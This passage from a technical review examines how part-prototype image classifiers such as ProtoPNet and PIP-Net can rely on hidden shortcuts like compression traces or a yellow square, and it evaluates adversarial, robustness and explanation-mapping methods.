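Image networks often lose accuracy when image quality changes, so the drop might come from general fragility rather than a learned shortcut. The ProtoPNets trained with random compression help to separate these explanations. Every image in each training batch had a 50 per cent chance of being compressed at 20 per cent quality, whatever its species, so compression no longer indicated which half of the species a bird belonged to. These models scored only 1.1 to 1.7 points lower when the images of half the species were compressed than on the original photographs, so compression removes little of what a ProtoPNet needs to recognise a bird. The large drop appeared only when compression was tied to particular species in training, as expected of a shortcut.

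Random compression also worked fairly well as a fix. On the original photographs, ResNet-34 scored 1.9 points lower than with ordinary training, VGG-19 scored almost the same and ResNet-18 scored slightly higher. The top similarity scores changed much less erratically between the two versions of a photograph, although Hoffmann and colleagues note that the problem did not disappear completely. They also knew which trace to add, whereas someone who does not know that their images differ in compression has no reason to choose it.

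Hoffmann and colleagues describe the compression artefacts as almost unrecognisable to people but report no test of whether people can spot them. Compression at 20 per cent quality is strong, and a careful viewer who zooms in may well see the artefacts. Their argument still holds, because it requires only that people see the same head in both versions, which they surely do. A more serious limitation is that they made the trace correlate perfectly with one half of the species, and correlations in real collections are rarely so exact.

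### Traces in ordinary image collections

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in 47 ordinary pretrained networks that turn images into vectors. They processed ImageNet photographs with one of six JPEG settings and trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from the vector alone. For some networks trained to match images with captions, the classifier was right more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing. It also did well on many networks trained with class labels, mostly those with the ConvNeXt architecture. Networks trained without labels generally encoded the settings least.

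They then classified each test image by its nearest neighbours among the training vectors, much as a prototype model does. They compressed either the training images of the correct class or those of all other classes in the same way as the test image. This changed the classifier's accuracy, because the similarity between two vectors depended on both what the images showed and how they had been processed.

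Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, looked for the cause in the training data. They used Cramér's V to measure how closely JPEG settings and classes are linked in ImageNet. It ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for the strongest possible association. The value was 0.047 for the usual 1,000-class collection and 0.067 for the larger one, which has about 21,000 classes. Networks pretrained on the larger collection encoded the settings more strongly, and the settings disturbed their class predictions more.

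Because the two groups of networks also differed slightly in their training, Stojnić and colleagues created the correlation themselves. They defined 22 JPEG settings and randomly assigned one to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each training image received its class's setting with a certain probability and otherwise a random one. They trained a ResNet-50 at each of several probabilities. As the correlation grew, accuracy rose on test images processed by the same rule and fell on the original test images, the same pattern as with the birds. Networks trained on stronger correlations also became better at identifying other properties, such as camera make, although only the JPEG settings had been tied to the classes.

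When the correlation was weak, however, accuracy on the original images did not drop noticeably. In the bird experiment, the species completely determined whether a photograph was compressed, which corresponds to a Cramér's V of 1. The values for ImageNet are far lower. The bird results are therefore closer to a worst case than to an estimate for a typical collection. A small collection could still come close to that worst case, for instance if one clinic supplied all the images of a disease and another supplied all the images of healthy controls.

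Stojnić and colleagues also found ways to reduce sensitivity to a trace without knowing the trace in advance. Training with colour changes, blurring and greyscale conversion greatly reduced a ResNet-50's sensitivity to both processing and camera settings. For already trained networks, they added a linear layer that made the JPEG setting harder to identify, which also reduced sensitivity to properties the layer had not been trained on. Neither study included a part-prototype model, but the results are relevant to ProtoPNet because its backbone is pretrained on ImageNet and may have similar sensitivities.

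### Moving a head to the stomach

For the other half of their condition, Hoffmann and colleagues looked for patches that the model scores as similar but that look nothing alike to a person. They took a correctly classified bird and one of its most active prototypes, such as a head prototype that the model matched to the bird's head. Then they computed a small amount of noise that would make the model match the same prototype to the wrong part of the bird, such as the stomach.

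Let g be the activation map of the prototype, S the positions where the match is now, and T the positions where it should go. For a photograph x, the search looks for the noise δ that makes this difference as large as possible:

(average of g(x + δ) over T) − (average of g(x + δ) over S), with every value in δ between −8/255 and 8/255

Under the limit, each colour value can change by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or about 3 per cent. Suppose the head has a similarity of 5 and the stomach 0.5, so the difference, stomach minus head, is −4.5. If the noise lowers the head to 1 and raises the stomach to 5.5, the difference becomes 4.5 and the highlighted region moves from the head to the stomach.

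The search method, projected gradient descent, is a standard way to create adversarial examples. It calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the difference, changes the pixels by up to 2/255 in the favourable direction, and cuts back any value that exceeds the limit. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated this 40 times and changed only the parts of the photograph that mattered for the two sets of positions. The method requires full access to the network because it calculates backwards through the backbone to the pixels.

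The noise was meant to make the explanation nonsensical while keeping the predicted label correct, unlike an ordinary attack, which changes the label. The model still predicted the right species for every noisy photograph in the main demonstration. The similarity scores at the wrong positions were also high, so a person who saw only the prediction and the score would have no warning that the explanation was wrong. In one pictured example, the stomach matched the head prototype better than the head had before the noise was added.

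### How much the noise proves

The pictured examples show the most striking outcomes, and Hoffmann and colleagues describe the additional ones as cases in which the attack worked. To measure how often it works, they ran it on 200 randomly chosen test photographs that the model classified correctly. It succeeded on 99.5 per cent of them with ResNet-18 and on 93.0 per cent with ResNet-34.

In each photograph, Hoffmann and colleagues attacked the five prototypes with the highest similarity scores, one after the other. A photograph counted as a success in these percentages if at least one of the five ended up with a higher score at some other position than at its original one. The prototype did not have to show a head, the new position could be anywhere else in the grid, and the score there did not have to be high in absolute terms, so a match that slid from the beak to the neck would count.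 The percentages show that small noise can almost always move at least one important match. The pictures show that the result can be absurd, such as a head found on the stomach, but how often this happens is unknown.

The successes refute the claim that a high similarity score always means two patches look alike to a person. They are much weaker evidence about the explanations people would normally see. Photographs don't normally contain noise optimised against a particular network, and a match that an attacker can move may still depend on the shape of the head when the image is unaltered. The noise may also exploit an adversarial bug in the network, in which case it reveals nothing about patterns in the data. Hoffmann and colleagues call the result "not overly surprising", given how easily noise misleads other networks.

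The compression experiment avoids this weakness. Hoffmann and colleagues did not optimise the test photographs against the model; they only left out a processing step. The models learned to use a trace that was in the training data, and the accuracy figures cover the entire test set. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about how a prototype model reaches its ordinary predictions, even though the correlation was artificial.

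Hoffmann and colleagues presented their findings as a call for caution and did not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) interprets the findings the same way. That interpretation seems right for the noise result, but the compression result is harder to reconcile with it. Researchers promoted prototypes partly as a way to expose shortcuts, and here the explanations looked sensible even though the model relied on a strong shortcut.

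### Training on attacked photographs

To defend against the noise, Hoffmann and colleagues adversarially trained two ProtoPNets, using a fast method that perturbs each training photograph in a single large step. This was not obviously going to help, because the training teaches a model to keep its predicted label under noise, but their attack leaves that label unchanged and shifts where in the image a prototype matches.

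| | ResNet-18, ordinary | ResNet-18, adversarial | ResNet-34, ordinary | ResNet-34, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on normal photographs | 75.8% | 56.3% | 79.6% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy when noise attacks the label | 0.0% | 15.8% | 0.0% | 24.2% |
| Photographs in which the attack moved a match | 99.5% | 34.0% | 93.0% | 27.0% |

Adversarial training cut the attack's success rate by about two thirds, so stability of the label and stability of the match are at least related. But it also lowered accuracy on normal photographs by about 20 points, and the attack still worked on more than a quarter of the photographs tested. The comparison may also slightly overstate the benefit of adversarial training, because the 200 photographs for each model came from those it classified correctly, and a model that recognises only 56 per cent of the birds probably recognises the easier ones.

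The zeros in the table show that an ordinary ProtoPNet's label is no safer than its explanation. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested a newer part-prototype model on ballot images, with attackers who could not see its parameters, and found that it was as vulnerable as ordinary models when judged by accuracy alone. Some researchers had hoped that prototypes would make a classifier harder to attack, because an attacker would also have to produce a plausible explanation.

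### Bird sounds

A large loss of accuracy can be avoided, at least when the test data differ from the training data. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) studies AudioProtoPNet, a prototype model that recognises birds by their calls. The model turns a recording into a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and pitch along the other, and compares parts of it with 20 prototypes per species. It is trained on recordings that usually contain one bird close to the microphone, and tested on recordings from fixed stations in the field, with wind, background noise and several birds calling at once.

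Their version of adversarial training penalizes the model when its output for a perturbed spectrogram differs from its output for the clean one. It also changes the network's weights slightly during training so that the model does not depend on their exact values. They tried two kinds of perturbation, one that raises the classification loss and one that changes the latent vectors as much as possible.

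They measured performance by mean average precision, which measures how well the model ranks recordings that contain a species above those that do not, averaged over species. On clean recordings, the mean across seven test collections was 0.38 with ordinary training, 0.42 with perturbations aimed at the classification loss, and 0.41 with perturbations aimed at the latent vectors. The gains tended to be larger where the test recordings differed more from the training recordings. This may explain the contrast with the bird photographs, whose training and test images come from the same collection. Fragile features are useful on such test images, so a model that stops using them loses accuracy, but they may have been of little use anyway on recordings from a different forest and microphone. The training methods also differ, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

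Heinrich and colleagues then tested the stability of the prototypes. For each recording they chose a random prototype and computed noise that would pull the latent vectors towards it. They scored the result in two ways, each between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning no damage. Performance robustness compares the precision before and after the attack:

performance robustness = exp(1 − precision before / precision after)

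Deformation robustness uses the same formula with the distance between the target prototype and the closest latent vector in the recording. The total score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either of them is low. With a noise limit of 0.1, they found:

| Training of AudioProtoPNet | Performance robustness | Deformation robustness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
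| Perturbations aimed at the latent vectors | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Perturbations aimed at the classification loss | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.65 |

Most of the rise in the total from 0.27 to 0.65 comes from performance, although Heinrich and colleagues read it as a large gain in the stability of the explanations. By the formula, performance scores of 0.18 and 0.52 mean that precision fell to roughly 37 and 60 per cent of its original value, respectively. The distance to the target prototype fell to about 77 per cent of its original value with ordinary training and to about 94 per cent with the better adversarial training. The prototypes became more stable, but even in the undefended model the attack had not brought the latent vectors very close to the target.

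None of these scores measures where in the spectrogram a prototype matches, which is what changed when the match moved from the bird's head to its stomach. They also don't measure whether a person would hear the matched sounds as similar. Attacks on the label with a noise limit of 0.05 or more still reduced performance robustness to below 0.01 for every model, regardless of how Heinrich and colleagues had trained it.

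### Limiting how far the backbone can stretch a change

Adversarial training protects a model only against changes like those it was trained on. A mathematical guarantee would cover every change up to a certain size. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, proved such guarantees for a shallow prototype network, which compares inputs directly with prototypes. In a network with a deep backbone, a guarantee about distances in latent space does not extend to changes in the image, because the backbone can turn a tiny change in pixels into a large shift in latent space.

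In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) tried to close this gap by limiting how much the backbone can stretch distances. A function is L-Lipschitz if any two inputs a distance d apart have outputs at most L · d apart. If the backbone is L-Lipschitz around the image, and the classifier's label stays the same whenever the latent vector moves by at most ε, then the whole model's label stays the same whenever the image changes by at most ε/L.

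For a classifier that picks the class of the nearest prototype, ε is half the difference between the distance to the nearest wrong-class prototype and the distance to the nearest right-class prototype. If these distances are 2.2 and 1.0, then ε is 0.6. With L = 3, no change to the image of size 0.2 or less can alter the label. Lowering L may not enlarge this range, because a backbone that stretches distances less also brings the prototypes closer together, which reduces ε.

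During training, Khan and colleagues added random noise to each image and penalised the backbone if the latent vector moved further than the limit set by L. This takes much less computation than adversarial training, which searches for the worst noise. They tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small set of ten easy ImageNet classes.

On the digits, a prototype classifier with the constrained backbone kept about 53 per cent accuracy under an attack that could change each pixel by up to a fifth of the brightness scale, while all the models without the constraint fell to nearly zero. The constraint did not reduce accuracy on normal digits, but it lowered normal accuracy from 79.18 to 76.49 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 76.40 to 67.19 per cent on Imagenette. It also improved robustness less consistently on those two datasets. On CIFAR-10, an attack that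 searches for the smallest change that flips the label needed changes of the same average size with and without the constraint.

The theorem does not guarantee these results, because training only discourages violations of the limit. At the settings Khan and colleagues chose, the backbone still violated the limit for 25 per cent of sampled image pairs on the digits and 95 per cent on CIFAR-10. Stronger penalties reduced violations but also accuracy, which fell to about 31 per cent on Imagenette at the highest setting. Khan and colleagues therefore call the robustness empirical. They also concede that on the colour photographs, the attacks still change the model's label at noise levels where a person would see the same object.

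Applying the method to ProtoPNet would require further work. Khan and colleagues used one prototype per class for the whole image, and their formula for ε assumes that the nearest prototype decides the label, whereas ProtoPNet adds up the scores of many parts. In principle, though, a limit on stretching would cover compression traces as well as crafted noise. If the backbone respected the limit, the latent vectors of a compressed photograph and its original could be no further apart than L times the pixel distance between the two images. But if the trace predicts the species, the classification loss pushes the backbone to separate the two versions, and the penalty opposes this. Khan and colleagues tested only deliberate attacks, so whether the penalty would prevent the separation is an open question.

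## Changing one visual property at a time

Hoffmann and colleagues found that ProtoPNet relied on compression by comparing photographs with and without compression traces. A similar comparison can show which visible property a prototype responds to. A prototype of a white pelican may stand for the white neck, the orange of the beak or the beak's shape, and its picture contains all three. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) proposed altering one property of a photograph at a time and measuring how much the prototype's similarity score drops.

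They note that people judge similarity mainly by shape, whereas some studies of convolutional networks have found a bias towards texture and others towards shape or colour.

### Five altered copies of each photograph

The method makes five altered copies of each photograph:

| Property | Alteration |
|---|---|
| Contrast | Blend every pixel with the photograph's average grey |
| Saturation | Blend every pixel with its own grey version |
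| Hue | Shift the colours, so that a blue bird turns purple |
| Shape | Warp the image along horizontal and vertical sine waves |
| Texture | Apply a noise-removal filter that smooths fine patterns but keeps the overall shape |

Nauta and colleagues left out brightness because people recognise objects at almost any level of daylight. They also left out size, position and angle because they considered suitably trained convolutional networks insensitive to them. That assumption looks doubtful for ProtoPNet. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) describes a test in which ProtoPNet found different prototypes, some from other classes, when the photograph's crop or angle changed.

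The alterations should be equally strong so that the five properties can be compared, but there is no obvious way to equate a shift in hue with a warped outline. Nauta and colleagues therefore adjusted each alteration until it moved the backbone's latent vectors for the training photographs by the same average distance. At this strength, a person can clearly see the changes, but the altered photographs stay close to the originals in latent space.

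If the backbone hardly reacts to a change in saturation, the adjustment strengthens the change until it does. As a result, the scores are poor evidence that the model as a whole relies more on hue than on saturation, though they can still show that one prototype depends more on hue than another does.

### From score changes to importance

For a single photograph, the importance of a property is the drop in the similarity score, where g is the score for the original and ĝ the score for the altered copy:

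local importance = g − ĝ

Both scores come from the same grid position. Without this rule, a match elsewhere could hide the drop.

The global importance describes the prototype in general. It is an average over all training photographs k, weighted by the original scores:

global importance = Σₖ (gₖ − ĝₖ) · gₖ / Σₖ gₖ

The weights are there because many photographs don't contain the part at all. If no feet are visible, a foot prototype scores low before and after any alteration, and the tiny difference says nothing about which property of the feet matters. Here is an example with invented numbers for a prototype whose picture shows red, webbed feet:

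| Training photograph | Original score | After changing hue | After warping shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feet in clear view | 5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Feet partly hidden | 4 | 2 | 3.7 |
| No feet visible | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The local importances of hue are 3, 2 and 0.1. Weighting them by the original scores gives a global importance of (3 · 5 + 2 · 4 + 0.1 · 1) / 10 = 2.31. The global importance of shape is only 0.37, so this prototype responds mainly to the red.

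The weighting may solve only part of the problem. The bird collection has 5,994 training photographs, or about 30 per species. If 30 photographs score 5 and all the others score 0.2, the others still carry almost 90 per cent of the weight. Their differences are close to zero, so they lower the importance scores of all five properties. The order of these importance scores is probably more informative than their size.

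### Red feet and striped eyes

Nauta and colleagues applied the method to the 2,000 prototypes of a ProtoPNet that had a DenseNet-121 backbone and recognised 78.3 per cent of the test birds. Most importance scores were positive, meaning that an alteration usually lowered similarity. Saturation and contrast had only a moderate influence. The scores for shape, texture and especially hue varied widely, so each matters a great deal to some prototypes and little to others.

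The scores often matched what the picture suggests. For example, hue dominated for a prototype that shows a yellow patch. But hue also dominated for a prototype that shows webbed feet, and shape had little importance, although a reader would probably assume that the shape of the feet mattered. Nauta and colleagues checked this by looking at the test photographs of other species that best matched the prototype, and found that it stood for red feet.

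Another prototype appeared to show a red eye, but hue was not very important to it. Its best matches from other species indicated that it represented dark and light stripes around the eye. A third, from the spotted catbird, looked green but matched a patch of a different colour in another species. Texture, contrast and shape explained the match, which fits the bird's dotted plumage.

All of these features are visible, and red feet may be a good way to recognise a bird. But someone auditing the model could mistakenly approve a prototype as "webbed feet" when it responds to something else.

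A corrected label for each prototype would not always be enough. One prototype depended mostly on shape overall, but matched some test photographs because of hue, texture or contrast. Prototypes that look the same can also respond to different properties. Four appeared to show much the same part of a white pelican, but one responded mostly to shape and contrast, two to hue and one to texture.

Nauta and colleagues also searched for redundant prototypes among the 9,000 possible pairs within a species. They found 63 identical pairs and another 93 that were very close in latent space, most of which had similar importance scores. They called the close pairs "visually similar", but because of the semantic gap, these pairs may not look alike to a person. The search therefore does not show how often prototypes that look alike respond to different things.

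### What the scores can miss

Nobody knows the correct importance scores for a trained network, so Nauta and colleagues checked whether the scores were stable by computing them once from the training photographs and once from the test photographs. They reported no significant difference, but their p-values are far below 0.05, which in an ordinary significance test would mean that the two sets of scores differ. Even perfect agreement would show only that the method gives repeatable scores. The red feet example is better evidence because it comes from looking at other matches, but it was hand-picked.

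A stronger test would use synthetic images whose relevant features are known beforehand. Nauta and Seifert recommend such data for checking prototype visualizations, and it would work equally well for checking importance scores.

The five properties also overlap. A filter that smooths texture can soften an outline, so the method attributes some of the effect of shape to texture. Nauta and colleagues tried to keep such side effects small and left correlations between the properties to future work. Changing one property at a time could miss a prototype that accepts either of two cues. If red colour or webbed shape is enough for a match, removing only one changes little, so both look unimportant.

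An altered photograph may also be unlike anything in the training data. A purple version of a blue bird may not resemble any real species, so a drop in its score could partly reflect how the network handles strange images. Nauta and colleagues kept the changes modest to reduce this risk, but that cannot exclude it. Nauta and Seifert note that researchers often raise the same objection to tests that remove or disturb pixels.

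The most serious limitation for finding hidden features is that someone has to think of a property before altering it. Compression is not among the five properties altered. The noise-removal filter might remove some of the blocky residue that compression leaves. A prototype that relied on compression would then get a high score for texture, and a reader would probably attribute that score to plumage.

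*This Looks Like Those* presents ProtoConcepts, a method that deals with ambiguous prototypes without altering any images. It represents each prototype by several training patches, so a viewer may notice, for example, that they are all the same shade of blue. This could separate colour from shape if the patches differ in shape. But the viewer still has to spot what the patches have in common, which she can't do if it is an invisible trace.

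### Many small changes at once

Altered images can also test how stable an explanation is. Nauta and Seifert call this continuity, meaning that similar images should get similar explanations. Accuracy alone measures continuity poorly because a model can make the same prediction for different reasons. They describe an earlier test in which ProtoPNet's accuracy dropped only slightly under large changes to brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and perspective.

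In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller present QuanProto, a software library with 22 measures for part-prototype models. Its continuity test raises brightness, contrast and saturation by 12.5 per cent each, shifts the hue slightly, adds noise and a slight blur, and compresses the image at 90 per cent JPEG quality. This compression is much milder than the 20 per cent quality used in the bird experiment. Together, these small changes are closer to the differences one might find between two cameras. Because the test makes them all at once, it can't show which property a prototype depends on.

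For the five prototypes with the highest scores in each image, the library measures how much the score changes and how far the best match moves. If a score falls from 5 to 4, the change is 20 per cent. If the best match moves one row down and two columns right on the grid, it has moved three steps. Other measures track the prototype's rank among all prototypes, the overall pattern of the activation map and the model's class scores.

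Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet and PIP-Net with ProtoPool, in which classes can share prototypes. ProtoPool subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the image from its highest similarity, so a prototype that matches everywhere gets a low score. All three models used a ResNet-50 backbone and a 7 by 7 grid, and were trained on images with random changes to colour and geometry.

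| Image collection | Classes | ProtoPNet accuracy | ProtoPool accuracy | PIP-Net accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 200 bird species | 70.2% | 67.3% | 74.0% |
| Cars196 | 196 car models | 82.6% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| NICO | 10 kinds of animal | 90.0% | 89.9% | 91.4% |

They also used AWA2, a collection of animal photographs, and had the models recognise several visible attributes in each image. The accuracies for birds and cars are generally below those in the original papers because the shared set-up was not ideal for any of the models. The charts of continuity results use a relative scale, so they show how the models rank but not how many points a typical score fell.

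### Simple features for an easier task

ProtoPNet was more sensitive to the changes on NICO than on the birds or cars. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that it tends to rely on simpler, low-level features, such as colour, when the classification task is easier. This is plausible, because a network may need fine details of the head to tell two similar sparrows apart, but only a rough mix of colours to separate two very different animals.

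But NICO differs from the other collections in more than difficulty. The researchers split it by colour so that the backgrounds in the training and test images would differ, and they cropped the birds and cars but not the NICO animals. ProtoPNet also had only 50 prototypes for NICO, compared with 2,000 for the birds. Any of these differences could have affected ProtoPNet's stability. An experiment that changed only the difficulty, for example by training on a few very different bird species and then on a few similar ones, would be more convincing.

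Chen and colleagues' rule for removing background prototypes made little difference. On the birds and cars, the prototypes' ranks became slightly more stable, but the predictions did not. ProtoPool was more robust than ProtoPNet on NICO and AWA2. Its best match tended to jump elsewhere even when the activation map's overall pattern stayed fairly stable, so an explanation marking only the best match would exaggerate the change.

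### What PIP-Net's stability leaves open

PIP-Net was the most stable of the three, both in its prototype scores and in where the prototypes matched. The ranks of its top prototypes fluctuated more, probably because their scores were nearly equal, so a tiny change could reorder them. The predicted class remained relatively stable.

Schlinge and colleagues expected this result because PIP-Net trains on pairs of altered copies. The other two models also saw altered images in training, but were trained only to predict the label. The test therefore shows that PIP-Net's training does what its designers intended. It is weaker evidence about kinds of change that were absent from training. The alterations were also unrelated to the classes, unlike the compression applied to images of half the bird species, so the test doesn't show that PIP-Net would ignore a trace that helps predict the label.

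QuanProto's contrast tests measure whether prototypes differ in latent space and in where they match. ProtoPNet's prototypes were close together in latent space and often matched in similar places. The researchers take this as a sign that the backbone mostly encodes general shape and colour instead of distinct parts. PIP-Net's prototypes were almost perfectly separated by location, partly because its softmax keeps two prototypes from both scoring highly in the same place.

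Distinct and stable prototypes can still be hard to understand. Nauta and colleagues designed PIP-Net to avoid prototypes that stand for several things, like the one covering both sun and dog in their toy task, but Schlinge and colleagues found signs of the same problem in it. They used relevance maps, which trace a score back to individual pixels, to highlight each prototype's region in the test photographs, then counted which annotated bird parts fell inside. Consistency was low for all three models, with PIP-Net only slightly ahead. In the pictured examples, they could often guess a prototype's meaning from one image, but the guess did not fit the nearest training image. PIP-Net's prototypes also focused more on the background in NICO and AWA2, so some of its stable matches may be to scenery.

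## A yellow square that spread through the stop-sign prototypes

A prototype's picture fails to reveal a compression trace, which people can barely see. A visible shortcut that sits in one place should be easier to handle, because an auditor could find the prototype that shows it, delete that prototype and keep the rest of the model. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, tried this repair on a ProtoPNet after adding a yellow square to photographs of stop signs.

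### Removing the two suspects

The photographs came from LISA, a collection of traffic signs filmed from a moving car. Gautam and colleagues merged its 47 types of sign into five classes: stop, yield, speed limit, restriction and warning. They placed a yellow square, resembling a sticky note, on every stop sign in the training set. They then trained a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 backbone and ten prototypes per class.

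The model recognised 100 per cent of the test stop signs when they had the yellow square and 6.5 per cent when they did not. As with the compressed bird photographs, an ordinary test set would not have revealed the shortcut.

In the pictures of the ten stop-sign prototypes, no highlighted region clearly picked out the square, but prototypes 6 and 8 seemed to cover part of it. The researchers tested this by removing prototypes singly and in pairs. Accuracy on the marked signs fell only when they removed 6 or 8, and it dropped to 21.6 per cent when they removed both. The pictures and the removal test both pointed to these two prototypes, so an auditor would have had good reason to think that removing them had removed the shortcut.

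Then they retrained the class weights and left the backbone and the other eight prototypes unchanged. The table also includes a second model, which was trained with the square on only half of the stop signs. They removed prototypes 4 and 9 from that model.

| Training stop signs with the square | Test stop signs | Full model | Two prototypes removed | Class weights retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
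| All | With square | 100% | 21.6% | 88.8% |
| All | Without square | 6.5% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| Half | With square | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Half | Without square | 94.6% | 93.0% | 94.5% |

In the first model, retraining raised accuracy on the marked signs by 67 points and left accuracy on the unmarked ones unchanged. New class weights can use only what the remaining eight prototypes respond to. If those prototypes had responded to the sign's outline or letters, accuracy on the unmarked signs should have risen too, because they have the same outline and letters. The eight prototypes must therefore have also responded to the square, and prototypes 6 and 8 had only contributed the most under the old weights.

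ProtoPNet's training does little to prevent this. None of its three loss terms rewards the ten prototypes of a class for differing from one another, and a square that appears on every stop sign and no other sign is a useful feature for each of them. The vector at one grid position can also depend on a large part of the photograph, so a prototype taken from beside the square may still encode it.

It is unclear why removing prototypes 6 and 8 raised accuracy on the unmarked signs from 6.5 to 38.2 per cent, since under ProtoPNet's usual class weights a stop-sign prototype can only help the stop-sign class. Gautam and colleagues do not explain the rise. They also appear to have retrained the weights on the same training set, where every stop sign had the square, so the new weights probably favoured it. Retraining on unmarked signs would have shown how much else the eight prototypes had learned.

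### Weaker links between square and sign

When half of the training stop signs had the square, the model also had to recognise signs without it, and it classified 94.6 per cent of those correctly. When a fifth had it, accuracy was 99.7 per cent on marked signs and 95.8 per cent on unmarked ones. The shortcut still had some influence but did little damage. Stojnić and colleagues later found much the same when they tied JPEG settings only loosely to classes.

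Gautam and colleagues chose prototypes 4 and 9 in the second model because the enlarged activation maps suggested that these two had learned the square. Removing them left accuracy on the marked signs at 100 per cent, which the researchers count as further evidence that the maps are misleading. This is weak evidence, because a model that recognises nearly all unmarked stop signs would recognise most marked ones even if the square no longer mattered. A better test would have been to paste the square onto yield signs and count how many the model then classified as stop signs.

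### Stop signs labelled as speed limits

In another experiment, Gautam and colleagues used the square to simulate a backdoor planted by an attacker. They put it on 15 per cent of the stop signs and labelled those images as speed limits. The trained model recognised 96.0 per cent of unmarked stop signs but 1.0 per cent of marked ones, and it classified most of the rest as speed limits. Anyone could exploit such a model by putting a yellow sticky note on a stop sign.

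One of the ten speed-limit prototypes had visibly learned the yellow square, and the other nine showed ordinary speed-limit signs. Deleting that prototype raised accuracy on marked stop signs to only 6.5 per cent, and retraining the class weights brought it back down to 2.5 per cent. Accuracy on unmarked stop signs hardly changed throughout.

This result is harder to explain by saying that the prototypes "contain" the square, because after projection the other nine stood for patches of speed-limit signs without the square. The backbone had probably learned to give stop signs with the square nearly the same vectors as speed-limit signs, just as the model in Nauta and colleagues' toy task could place a sun and a dog close together. If so, the pictures of the nine prototypes were accurate and the problem was in the backbone, which deleting a prototype does not change. Any later tool that removes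 prototypes has the same limitation.

The square was artificial and conspicuous, it affected one class out of five, and the classes were so broad that the model needed few details to separate them. A classifier for 200 similar bird species might be less able to use all ten prototypes of a class for one cue. The experiments therefore show that a visible shortcut can spread across prototypes, but not how often this happens in practice.

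### From the similarity score back to the pixels

ProtoPNet's display enlarges a 7 by 7 activation map, which is too coarse to separate the square from the sign around it. Gautam and colleagues replaced this display with Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP). PRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides an ordinary classifier's output among the pixels of the image. PRP instead divides the similarity score of one prototype, working backwards through the model. The amount assigned to a pixel, or to any number inside the network, is its relevance.

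The first step gives the whole similarity score to the grid position where the prototype matched best. All other positions get zero, because the model discarded their scores when it took the maximum.

The second step divides the score among the 128 numbers, or channels, of the vector at that position. A channel gets a larger share the closer its value z is to the prototype's value p:

closeness of channel c: γ_c = 1 / ((z_c − p_c)² + ε)

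relevance of channel c = similarity score · γ_c / (sum of all γ + ε)

Here ε is again 0.0001.

The third step carries the relevance down through the layers of the backbone. Each neuron divides its relevance among the inputs that raised its value, in proportion to how much each one raised it, and inputs that lowered the value get nothing. If a neuron has a relevance of 2 and its inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2, they receive 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The first layer uses a slightly different rule that accounts for the lowest and highest possible pixel values. The resulting map has the same resolution as the photograph. One map takes about 0.7 seconds, according to *This looks More Like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the paper.

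The earlier toy example shows a weakness in the second step. The prototype was (1, 1), for a head and a compression trace, and a patch with the vector (1, 0.9) had a similarity of 4.61. The head channel matches exactly, so its closeness is 10,000, while the trace channel's is about 99. The head therefore receives 4.56 of the 4.61 points and the trace 0.05. But the score depends on both almost equally, since setting either coordinate to zero lowers it to about 0.69. PRP assigns the most relevance to the channels that best match the prototype, which are not always the ones that affect the score most. This could hide an invisible trace from an auditor who is looking for it.

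### What the new maps showed

Gautam and colleagues applied PRP to the model trained with the square on half of the stop signs. For a marked test sign, the enlarged activation maps highlighted broad areas next to the square. The PRP maps of all ten prototypes assigned relevance to the square itself, seven of them strongly. The map for prototype 5 highlighted both the square and the letters "ST". An enlarged map with a single peak could not have shown these two separate regions.

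Sorting the maps by eye, the researchers found prototypes that relied mainly on the square, others that relied on the lettering and others on the corners of the sign. They left out prototypes 6 and 8, which had high similarity scores even for random noise and so had learned nothing specific. (This is a different model from the one in which prototypes 6 and 8 had seemed responsible for the shortcut.)

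To compare the two kinds of map, they started with an image of random pixels and gradually filled in pixels from a real stop sign, beginning with those that a map ranked as most relevant. If the ranking is right, the similarity score should rise quickly. Averaged over 50 photographs and all the stop-sign prototypes, the score rose faster with PRP's ranking than with that of the enlarged maps, both with and without the square.

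Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, ran an independent test in the other direction, masking up to 2 per cent of an image, most relevant pixels first, and tracking how much of the similarity score was left. On their scale, 200 means that masking had no effect, and lower is better. For the prototypes of a ProtoPNet trained on cars, enlarged maps scored 91, PRP 61, and SmoothGrad, which averages the model's sensitivity to each pixel over several noisy copies of the image, 68. With one backbone trained on birds, SmoothGrad did slightly better than PRP. These results suggest that PRP tends to find pixels that matter, but that SmoothGrad does too.

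### How the maps can mislead

PRP is a post-hoc method, so it can also misrepresent the model. In the backbone, it uses a rule that *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) had already criticised because maps made with it depend very little on the network's later layers.

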